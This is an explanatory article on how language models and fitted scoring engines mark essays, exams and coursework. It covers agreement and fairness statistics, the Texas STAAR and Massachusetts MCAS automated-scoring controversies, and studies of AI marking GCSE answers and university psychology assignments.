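# Language models as evaluators of human performance at work and school

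## How a model scores a person, and how the score can be checked

Automated scoring means using a computer program to give a number or grade to something a person has written or said. Schools and examination bodies use it for essays and short answers, universities for coursework, and language-testing companies for recorded speech. Employers, often through software suppliers, use it for job interviews, résumés and customer phone calls. Since late 2022, much of the interest has moved to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can follow written instructions. Given a marking guide and a pupil's essay, such a model will return a mark in seconds. Specialists in educational testing have developed fairly exact ways to check whether such marks deserve trust.

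Every program of this kind works on text or numbers, so a handwritten exam script must first go through character recognition. A speech recogniser usually turns an interview or a call into a transcript, sometimes accompanied by measurements of pitch, pace and loudness. Mistakes at this stage carry over into the score.

### Fitted engines and prompted models

Building an automated scoring engine starts with trained markers, who score a large set of answers against a rubric, the written description of what earns each mark. The builders then turn every answer into a list of numbers, called features, such as its length or its rate of spelling mistakes. A fitting procedure adjusts the weight on each feature until the program's output is as close as it can get to the markers' scores. The builders check the result on marked answers that they kept out of the fitting. The program then scores every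 new answer using the same features and weights.

Engines differ in where their features come from. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, describes engines whose designers pick perhaps 1,500 features by hand. An expert can trace how such an engine arrived at a score. The designers must decide whether to use features like length, which may bring the scores closer to human marks without being relevant to the test's purpose. A deep neural network derives its own features during training, and these may mean nothing to a human reader. Builders can also fine-tune a ready-made language model, which means training it further on marked answers. All these engines learn human judgement, including its faults, from examples marked by people.

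Zero-shot scoring uses no marked examples, and nobody fits the model to the task. Someone puts the question, the rubric and the pupil's answer into a prompt, asks a general model for a mark, and reads the mark off the reply. The model builds the reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Some users add a few marked answers to the prompt for the model to compare with, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

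Prompted models appeal to exam boards that write new questions every year and so have no marked answers to train a model on. An engine built on hand-picked features always gives the same answer the same score, but a prompted model may not, and its owner can update it without notice. Williamson mentions a model that returned a punctuation mark instead of a score. Turning down the "temperature", the setting that governs randomness, made the marks of some models vary more. A prompted model can also give reasons for its mark, but research that Williamson reviews found that these may be rationalisations of a score that rests on something else.

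The two methods also differ in where they can pick up prejudice. A fitted engine can learn it from the markers' scores, and a prompted model can learn it from the text it was trained on. A fine-tuned language model can learn it from both.

The idea of scoring essays by machine dates from the 1960s, when Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade (1966), which predicted human marks by linear regression from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later engines such as e-rater and IntelliMetric used machine learning and many more linguistic features, and automated scoring became an established part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and of TOEFL, a test of English. From 2019 researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on sets of marked essays. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone with a browser could have a model score essays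 zero-shot, meaning without giving it any marked examples. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of how well such general models match human raters, all but three of them from 2024 or 2025. The reported agreement ranged from no better than chance to almost perfect, so an average would mean little.

### Construct, validity and the human benchmark

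A score's construct is the ability or quality it is meant to measure, such as skill in argument or command of spoken English. A construct-irrelevant feature is anything that affects the score without being part of the construct, such as the length of an essay or the loudness of a recorded interview. A score can also miss part of its construct. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies in which language models scored argumentative essays. They found that the traits on the scoring sheets overwhelmingly concerned language and rhetoric, and few concerned whether the reasoning was sound. A model's scores could therefore match the human marks on nearly all of those traits and still show little about how well a pupil argues.

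Validity is how far the evidence supports reading and using a score as its makers intend. In the tradition that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and never to a test or a program in the abstract. An essay score might be good evidence for placing a student in a writing class and poor evidence for turning down a job applicant. The professional standards for testing in the United States list five sources of evidence. For an essay test they come to something like this:

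- content: whether the tasks sample the skill in question
- response processes: whether the score comes from the qualities it is supposed to reflect
- internal structure: whether the parts of the score hang together as theory predicts
- relations to other variables: whether the score goes with other measures of the same skill
- consequences: what the use of the score does to pupils and teaching

Criterion validity, which falls under relations to other variables, is how well a score predicts an important outcome, such as later job performance. It matters most in hiring, because an interview score that exactly reproduces recruiters' ratings is of little use if those ratings do not predict who does the job well. For a school examination, it matters more whether the marks reflect what pupils learned from the curriculum.

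Consistency means that the same work gets the same score on another day, or from another run of the same model. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) distinguishes it from robustness, which means that the score stays stable when something trivial changes, such as a few stray typing errors. Neither property makes a score valid, since even a program that only counts words is perfectly consistent.

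Most evaluations start from the human benchmark, which is how closely two trained people agree when they score the same work. This is sensible because markers disagree with each other, often widely on long answers, and nobody can reasonably expect a program to agree with one marker much better than a second marker would. But agreement with human markers is not the same as validity, for reasons that testing specialists have argued over for years.

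A program can give the right marks for the wrong reasons. Good essays tend to be longer than weak ones, so a program that relies on length will agree with the markers quite well until pupils find out and start padding. Williamson cites research in which automated engines correlated highly with human marks although the engines and the people used different features. Agreement alone supports only the claim that the program predicts what a marker would have given, not that it measures the quality being assessed as the marker does, let alone better.

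Human markers disagree largely because of individual quirks, which partly cancel out over many markers, whereas a program that overweights spelling does so in every script, so weak spellers lose marks each time. The human marks may also be poor measures of what the test is meant to measure, in which case a program's close match to them proves little. Williamson treats the evidence for the human marks as the limit on what agreement with them can show.

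Debelak and Ziegler propose a more direct check, which is to damage the work on purpose and see how the score changes. Ten random typing errors should hardly change a score for overall writing quality, while fifty, or a broken structure, should lower it. Testers can also submit essays whose proper mark is obvious, such as fluent prose on the wrong topic. Some of these tests have exposed scoring errors. In one comparison that Williamson describes, engines built on BERT were more likely than an older feature-based engine to give too high a mark to shuffled words and off-topic essays.

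### Agreement and consistency in numbers

The standard measure of agreement in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the usual formula, which comes down to a single ratio:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the total penalty for disagreements between the human's marks and the program's, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the total expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random. The penalty on each essay is the square of the difference between its two marks, so a difference of two marks adds four times as much as a difference of one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean worse agreement than chance.

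Take four pupils to whom a human marker gave 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two programs that scored the same work.

| | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 4 | Exact matches | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Scorer A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Scorer B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each scorer misses two pupils by one mark, so the squared errors add up to 2 in both cases. Their QWKs differ because of the chance term. Pairing every human mark with every one of A's marks gives sixteen squared differences with a total of 24, or 6 for every four pairs, so A's QWK is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. For B the sixteen squared differences total 40, or 10 for every four pairs, so B's QWK is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. A's QWK is lower for the same errors because A's marks are clustered in the middle of the scale, where even random pairing would put them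 fairly close to the human marks.

This clustering is called score compression. Weak work gets too many marks and strong work too few. QWK penalises it, as it should, but scorer B, which has the higher QWK, puts the two best pupils in the wrong order. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses conventional bands that would class B's agreement as "almost perfect" and A's as only "substantial". A school using B's marks to award a prize for the best essay would choose the wrong pupil, while A's marks would leave it with a tie to break. If the marks decided who passes, with a pass mark of 2, B would be the better choice, because A passes a pupil whom the human marker failed. No single statistic can show which scorer is better unless we know what the marks are for.

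QWK has other weaknesses. It can mislead in either direction when most essays get the same few marks, as *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns. That study also counted how often two scores fell within one mark of each other, and both A and B would be within one mark for all four pupils. Builders can raise QWK without improving the ranking of any essay. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the American testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out that rescaling a program's scores to the same average and spread as the human ones maximises QWK.

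The same memorandum gives the customary thresholds, which are rules of thumb. A program's QWK with human marks should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. The average machine and human marks should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question that passed comfortably, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but whose automated scores poorly predicted the "true" mark, meaning the average a response would get from very many markers. It is therefore prudent to report several measures, as the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* does for the engine that scores the state's school tests.

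To measure consistency, and for ratings of speech and interviews, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the people rated rather than the rater or the occasion. Suppose one model gives three speakers 2, 3 and 4, and a second gives them 3, 4 and 5. The variance between speakers is 1 and the variance between the models is 0.5, so the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Some researchers use a version that ignores differences in severity, which would give these two models a perfect ICC of 1. That version is reasonable if both models score every candidate, but if half the candidates go to the stricter model, it leaves out a difference that is unfair to them.

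An ICC also depends on who is in the sample. The same amount of random variation in scoring produces a lower ICC when the people scored are similar than when they differ widely, so ICCs from different populations are hard to compare. A high ICC over repeated runs also does not show that the scores are accurate. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, a study of neuropsychological tests, found that models were more consistent than human raters across repeated scoring but had statistically similar error rates. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) assessed accuracy, self-consistency and rater effects such as severity separately in each of ten models.

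### Testing for fairness

A program can agree well with human markers overall and still treat some groups worse than others. Comparing the groups' average scores will not reveal this, because the groups may differ in the quality of their work. Researchers have three main study designs for separating unfair scoring from differences in quality.

The conditional score gap is the difference in model scores between groups whose work received the same human score. Imagine 100 essays from each of two groups, X and Y. Human markers gave a 4 to 60 of X's essays and a 3 to the other 40, while they gave a 4 to 40 of Y's essays and a 3 to the other 60. The model averages 4.0 on X's fours and 3.0 on X's threes, but 3.7 and 2.7 on Y's. Its overall average is therefore 3.6 for X and 3.1 for Y, a difference of 0.5. The difference in human marks accounts for 0.2 of this. The remaining 0.3 is the conditional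 score gap, since the model scores Y's essays 0.3 lower than X's at each human score. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses a regression version, which measures how much of the model's error the pupils' background explains after controlling for the human score.

This comparison depends on the accuracy of the human marks. Suppose the markers took half a mark off Y's essays for dialect, although the rubric covered only argument. An essay from Y with a human score of 4 would then deserve 4.5, but it would be compared with essays from X that deserve 4. A model that exactly reproduced the markers' bias would show no gap and pass, while a model without that bias would score Y's essays half a mark higher and appear to favour Y. Random error in the marks can also distort the comparison. If Y's work is weaker on average, a larger share of its 4s should have been 3s, so even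 an accurate model will score those essays slightly lower than X's. Some researchers therefore compare pupils with the same estimated true mark rather than the same awarded mark.

Fairness also has more than one definition. A conditional gap of zero means that pupils who do equal work get equal scores. A college that sees only the model's score may care more about whether applicants with equal scores are equally able. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, applied several definitions to data from an English proficiency test and concluded that they may call for different remedies, and that no system may be able to satisfy them all. Employment law often relies on selection rates instead, using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

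A counterfactual test compares a model's scores with each other, so it needs no human marks and isn't affected by human markers' prejudices. The researcher changes one cue in the work, such as the dialect or a name, keeps the content the same, and has the model score both versions. Any consistent difference comes from the cue. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to writing style in mathematics, programming and essay tasks. Changing only the cue is hard, because rewriting an essay in another dialect may also make it clearer or vaguer. And if the rubric rewards standard grammar, part of the score difference reflects what the rubric is meant to measure and is not evidence of bias.

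Researchers can also attach different demographic labels to the same piece of work, which avoids rewriting it. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the researcher Warr gave ChatGPT identical pieces of writing with descriptions of imaginary 13- and 14-year-olds who differed in race, social class and type of school. The scores changed with the descriptions. Like the counterfactual test, this method uses no human marks, so prejudice in those marks cannot distort the result.

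Random variation can, however. *AgentFairBench* (2026) writes the score of profile $s$ under label $g$ on run $r$ as

$$X_{s,g,r} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_g + \varepsilon_{s,g,r}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ the strength of the profile, $\beta_g$ the effect of the label and $\varepsilon_{s,g,r}$ the variation from one call of the model to the next. With six labels, the highest and lowest of the six scores will differ even if every $\beta_g$ is zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, the range of six scores is on average more than twice the range of two, so a researcher who compares six labels with a mere pair of repeat runs will find discrimination where there is none. The remedy is to submit the identical input many times and compare like with like.

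The label design also differs somewhat from ordinary marking, because an exam script seldom includes the candidate's race or income. The script does show how the candidate writes, and a model that ignores an explicit label may still respond to dialect or phrasing associated with race or income.

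## Computer scoring of state school tests in Texas and Massachusetts

A computer now scores most written answers in Texas's state school tests. Pupils take the tests, called STAAR (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness), every year from third grade into high school, and the state uses the results to grade schools and districts from A to F. The Texas Education Agency introduced an automated scoring engine in December 2023, as part of a redesign that added an essay to the reading test at every grade. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the agency had mentioned its interest in automated scoring to a legislative committee in August 2022, but did not announce the change until autumn 2023, at a conference and in training for test coordinators.

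The agency defends computer scoring by estimating that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Those are good reasons to prefer the engine if its scores are accurate enough for how the state uses them.

### How an answer reaches a human scorer

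The contractor, Cambium Assessment, fits the scoring engine separately to each question, using human-scored answers from earlier trials. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine first scores every English-language answer. Trained people then rescore at least a quarter of them, and their scores replace the engine's. People score all the Spanish-language tests.

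People score a random tenth of answers as a check. Expert scorers take unusual answers, such as those full of words that did not appear in the fitting data. A separate small model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates also go to people, labelled "low confidence". In spring 2024, people scored about 28% of the state's 9.69 million reading and language arts answers: 10% as the random check, 2% because they were unusual and 16% for low confidence. The low-confidence share was above a tenth because Cambium fitted the engine twice that season and each version flagged its own set of answers.

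The confidence estimate seems to identify the answers that are harder to score. In the Texas Education Agency's technical report on that season, the engine matched the final human score on 87% of short answers in the random sample, but only 72% of those flagged for low confidence. Two human scorers also agreed with each other less often on the flagged answers.

An essay gets an automatic zero, without a person reading it, if it has eight words or fewer, mostly copies the reading passage, is mainly in Spanish or amounts to "I don't know". In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-graders' essays got a zero under these rules. Most of those zeros are probably right, since a five-word essay can't earn much under any rubric. But the random check skips these essays, so the published agreement figures don't show whether the rules work.

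The random check is the best evidence about the engine for the essays it covers, because nobody picked those essays for looking wrong. Quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the customary 0.70, but individual pupils could still get quite different marks. Each essay gets one score out of 6 for ideas and another out of 4 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. On each of these, the engine matched the human score exactly for 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed by more than one point for 7% to 13%. Cambium, which built the engine, also did this analysis.

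### What is inside the engine

The engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT in that it can only return a score, and its builders fitted it to marked answers to the same question. State officials draw a weaker distinction, that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. A chatbot's weights don't change between answers either. The officials also leave out that Cambium refits the engine on human-scored answers from the current season, then scores every answer again with the new version. The agency has itself told the Hays Free Press that "foundational aspects" of the engine "could be considered AI".

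The technical report describes two models whose outputs the engine combines, one it calls "classical" and one it doesn't name. If their scores for an essay differ by more than a point, the essay goes to an expert. The Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023) gives more detail in its slides on Cambium's engine. They pair a classical model, built on measures of grammar, spelling and vocabulary, with a language model fine-tuned on answers to each question, and report that the language model usually does better. In Texas, the unnamed model agreed with its human scorer more often than the classical model did with its own on all sixteen essay scores in the random sample. Cambium's staff had also published research on the method in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021).

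The Texas engine very probably contains a language model, though the Texas documents don't confirm it. If it does, the results apply to a model fine-tuned for one question, combined with older methods and backed by human scorers. They provide almost no evidence of how well a general chatbot would mark the same essays from instructions alone. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state in court, has similarly said that nobody is pasting pupils' essays into ChatGPT and asking for a score.

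### What the rescoring figures can show

A district that doubts a score, or hears from a parent who does, can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The district pays a $50 fee only if the score stays the same, and the agency never lowers a score on review (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025).

Requests to review reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given the original score in 58% of those cases and people in the other 42%.

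In 2026, about 21% of requests (13,300 of 64,489) led to a higher score. This is not the engine's error rate, because the districts chose which papers to send. An agency official told one superintendent that districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of a change, and the fee gives them a reason to do so. In 2025, with some reviews still pending, about 28% of requests had led to a higher score. Districts made three times as many requests in 2026, so the rate would be expected to fall if they had started with their most promising papers, but the questions and the engine also changed between the two years.

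The rule against lowering scores matters just as much. If a second scorer is no better than the first and sometimes disagrees in either direction, only the upward disagreements change scores, and they count as corrections. In the 2024 random sample, two trained people gave an essay the same mark for ideas, or for language, only 60% to 74% of the time. If half of their disagreements were upward, 13% to 20% of essays would gain from a second reading even if nothing had gone wrong with the first. This comparison is rough because a pupil's reported score adds several such marks together, but a rate of 21% could arise without any fault specific to the engine.

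A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had challenged the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The agency prefers to compare the number of raised scores with the number of tests taken, which makes it look small. In 2025, nearly 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests had their scores raised, or about 0.2%. That isn't an error rate either, because nobody had asked for the other tests to be rescored.

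The 58% to 42% split is just as hard to interpret. Computers score far more answers than people do, so they are likely to account for more of the corrections. Interpreting the split requires knowing how many of the 64,489 requested papers each had scored first, and the reported figures don't include that. The table shows three possibilities.

| Share of requested papers first scored by computer | Computer-scored papers raised | Human-scored papers raised |
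|---|---|---|
| 72% (the share of all answers in spring 2024) | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

If the rescoring requests had the same mix of human-scored and computer-scored papers as the 2024 answers, a human-scored paper was almost twice as likely to have its score raised, but if they were evenly split, a computer-scored paper was more likely to. Even if we knew the true mix, we still couldn't tell whether people or the computer scored better, because the routing rules send people the borderline and odd answers, on which any two scorers are more likely to differ.

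The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by how districts selected tests for rescoring. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across all grades, scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests the district submitted. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Districts also selected which tests to submit in other grades, so something was probably wrong with third-grade scoring that year, whether in the scoring engine, the automatic zeros or the way people applied the rubric. The agency's general reply to complaints, that writing scores naturally vary, doesn't explain why third grade stood out so much.

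In September 2026, the agency said that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on their reading tests. Menchaca (2026) explains in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that these changes came from an annual review of "text entry" questions, where a pupil types a number, a word or a phrase. The engine scores only longer answers, so it had scored none of these. The agency's experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of 1.7% of them. The 27,200 cases are therefore not evidence about the engine, and adding them to the 13,300 would mix two kinds of question and two kinds of review.

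### The Massachusetts error

There is much less doubt in Massachusetts than in Texas that something went wrong with the scoring. The state's MCAS tests use automated scoring only for English essays, and people mark the shorter written answers. The state's education department (DESE) describes the arrangement in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, a computer gives the first score and a person checks 10% of essays. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person.

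In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a six. After the district reported the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged the rescoring. The state says the issue was resolved by early August.

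The public learned of the scoring errors later, from the broadcaster NBC10. The state told Boston.com that a temporary technical issue had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, spread across 145 districts (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*). The state said this averaged one or two students per affected district, but its figures work out to nearly ten essays per district.

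The error rate was about 0.2%, which helps explain why the routine human check might miss such a fault. If people had checked a tenth of the faulty essays, they would have seen about 140 of them among some 75,000 checked essays, where scorers often disagree for ordinary reasons. A random check of that size gives a good estimate of the engine's average performance but is poor at finding a rare fault unless someone looks specifically for very large differences in scores. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking two in ten would still leave most of the faulty scores uncorrected unless the state used the first few it found to track down the rest.

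New Jersey adopted computer scoring for its state tests in 2026. A state can return to human scoring for a while when it introduces new questions. New Hampshire, which like Texas uses Cambium's engine, had relied on automated scoring for at least five years when it introduced new essay prompts. Gibson reports in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that people then scored all the essays for a year, partly to produce scores to train the next engine.

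### Who finds the errors, and whose scores change

In both states, schools found wrong scores that the official checks had missed. Massachusetts releases preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. After one teacher reported a problem, the contractor looked for the same fault statewide, and pupils in other districts got new scores even if their schools hadn't noticed it. In Texas, a rescoring request covers only one pupil's test, so if one district finds an undermarked essay, a similar essay in another district keeps its score unless someone there also makes a request.

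Requesting a rescore takes money and staff time. About 3,500 of the tests that Dallas submitted in 2025 came back unchanged, which at $50 each comes to roughly $176,000. Superintendent Stephanie Elizalde decided that the risk was worth taking. At the district's Thomas Jefferson High School, scores rose on 22 of the 59 submitted tests, and seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it, which let some of them avoid a remedial class. Principal Ben Jones said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to pay the $50 themselves. Alpine, a district of about 900 students in West Texas, submitted a sample of 79 tests, and scores rose on about 37% of them.

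Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to media coverage and to superintendents talking to each other. If she is right, a pupil's chance of a second reading has depended partly on how well connected the superintendent is. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature would have required that parents be told about machine grading. It would also have made human rescores free for pupils who failed, but parents would still have had to ask in writing.

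Texas now has a person rescore the essay of any student who is one point short of the next performance level, whether or not the school has asked. House Bill 8 requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced an early start with the December 2025 high school exams. The rule helps when a single point changes the result, but it would usually miss an error like the one in Lowell, because a student who wrongly loses six points is likely to end up well below the next level.

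## Marking British exams and university coursework

The Texas engine needs answers that people have already scored. British exam boards and universities rarely have these for a new question, so their obvious option is zero-shot scoring by a general model. Two studies from 2026 tried this on real students' work. In June, researchers at the education company Medly AI concluded that general models already work as a reliable second marker for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. But in October, a team from Cambridge and other universities concluded that such models were not ready to mark undergraduate coursework.

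### The GCSE study

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to 328 mock exam questions in English language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. About 15% of the answers (44% in maths) contained handwriting or drawings, which the models had to read from an image. The researchers gave each model a one-sentence instruction to apply the mark scheme and return a whole number. They set every model to its lowest level of reasoning to see how well the cheapest kind of marking could work.

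The researchers calculated the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the model and each of the two examiners, then compared the average with the QWK between the examiners.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners (QWK) | Examiner with examiner (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

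A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other, because examiners' marks contain random error. Suppose each examiner gives the mark that a large panel would settle on, plus some random error. If two examiners' marks correlate at $r$, a marker who always gave the panel's mark would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{r}$, because only one of the two sets of marks would contain error. For English, where two examiners agree at 0.65, that ceiling is $\sqrt{0.65}$, or about 0.81, treating QWK loosely as a correlation. The best model's 0.75 lies between these two figures, which would make sense if its marks contain less random error than an examiner's.

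The English result is the most striking but has the least evidence behind it, with 899 answers to only eight questions. Fox and colleagues weighted each question by its maximum mark, so a 40-mark story counts ten times as much as a four-mark question, and one or two long tasks can dominate the average. They also chose the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its performance, though most of the other models came close to the examiners or matched them. In maths, the best model's lead is barely distinguishable from zero.

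The questions came from Medly's own mock papers, which imitate GCSE papers. All three authors work for Medly, which has a commercial interest in people trusting AI marking. The company has released part of the data, so others can check some of the results.

Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120 depending on the model, and the expensive models were not reliably better. The models also differed in severity. On English essays, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to neutral on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. An exam board that changed models between years could therefore shift everyone's English marks without changing the mark scheme. Fox and colleagues propose using AI as a second marker, which is also the realistic role because Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker.

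### The three-university study

For *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. Academic staff had already marked them for students' degrees, on the usual British scale from 0 to 100. A mark of 70 or more is a First, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same assignments in March 2026.

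The researchers wrote 27 versions of the prompt by varying three elements, each with three options. They included no rubric, a short version with the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric. They left out how common each grade was, stated it, or stated it and also warned the model against bunching its marks in the middle. They asked for a mark straight away, a judgement on each criterion, or a degree class first and then a mark within it. They tried every version on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate one for each model, and used it to mark the other 608.

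The best QWK, from averaging the three models, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. The best single model was only about 0.01 lower at each university. Gemini's mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 62% of the Cambridge assignments and 34% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project's earlier results, gave a headline figure of around half, which hides most of the difference between universities.

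How bad 0.35 or 0.62 is depends on how closely human markers agree with each other. No second marker had independently marked these assignments, so Corsi and colleagues used older research for comparison. Dracup found in 1997 that first and second markers on a psychology degree correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 in compulsory courses, and below that range in some optional ones. Laming (1990) put the correlation for university exam answers at 0.47 to 0.72. The best single model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, which is within the human range, but 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, just below it. The comparison favours the models because correlation doesn't measure how harshly they mark or how much they compress the range of scores, and compression was their main fault.

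### How far the models compressed the marks

All three models pulled marks towards a point near 61. Corsi and colleagues fitted a line predicting the machine mark from the human one and got a slope of 0.27 for the models' average, where perfect agreement would give 1. Two essays that people had marked 20 apart came out about 5 apart. With the average marks filled in, the line is roughly

$$\text{machine mark} \approx 61 + 0.27 \times (\text{human mark} - 63.5)$$

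so an essay with a human mark of 75 gets about 64, and one with 45 gets about 56. The First becomes an upper second and the Third becomes a lower second. The average errors in each part of the scale show the same thing.

| Human mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Some of this would happen with any second marker. Some essays with a 75 got a generous marker, and their marks would drop on a second reading. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, essays 20 marks apart on the first marking will be 12 apart, on average, on the second. The errors at the ends of the scale are therefore partly errors in the human marks. But the published correlations between human markers would give slopes of between 0.47 and 0.93, and the models' slope is well below that, at 0.27. Models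 also compress the scale considerably when they rate job interviews.

Randomness in the models doesn't explain their wrong marks. Each model marked 165 assignments five times, and the intraclass correlation between runs was between 0.97 and 1.00. If a student appealed and the same model marked the work again, the student would nearly always get the same wrong mark.

### Why averaging and better prompts did not help

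Averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual mistakes, and the same reasoning suggests using several models. How much it helps depends on how far their errors go together. If $k$ markers each have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two markers' errors correlate at $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging the marks of three markers whose errors are unrelated makes the standard deviation of the error 42% smaller than a single marker's. The three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so averaging their marks reduces it by only about 3%. Corsi and colleagues found that a weighted average of the three was no better than the best single model at any of the universities, though using it meant they didn't have to know in advance which model would be best.

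All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues interpret this as a shared bias. But each assignment had only one human mark, which could itself be wrong. If a lecturer gives a decent essay a poor mark, three accurate models will all appear to err upwards. The compression suggests that much of the shared error comes from the models, but the error correlations alone can't show how much. They do show that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a mark is right. The three models agreed most closely with each other at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the lecturers.

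The full rubric made Gemini's marks worse by 1.3 points on average and made no real difference to Claude's or GPT's. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. Telling the models how common each grade was brought Claude and Gemini about half a mark closer to the human marks but further lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low. The explicit warning against bunching marks made Claude slightly less accurate and did not improve the other two models.

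Prompt wording mattered much more for some models than others. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the 27 prompt versions, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. A prompt that ranked high at one university often ranked low at another, but that comparison used only 27 Cambridge and 32 Nottingham assignments, so much of the difference in rankings could be due to chance.

A university could also try to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude gave raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks as well, to match the spread of human marks, raised QWK to 0.49. The second correction would seem to have worked if judged by QWK alone, but it raised the average error to 7.6 marks, higher than before any correction, because stretching also moves wrongly marked essays further from their proper marks.

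### What the machine marks follow

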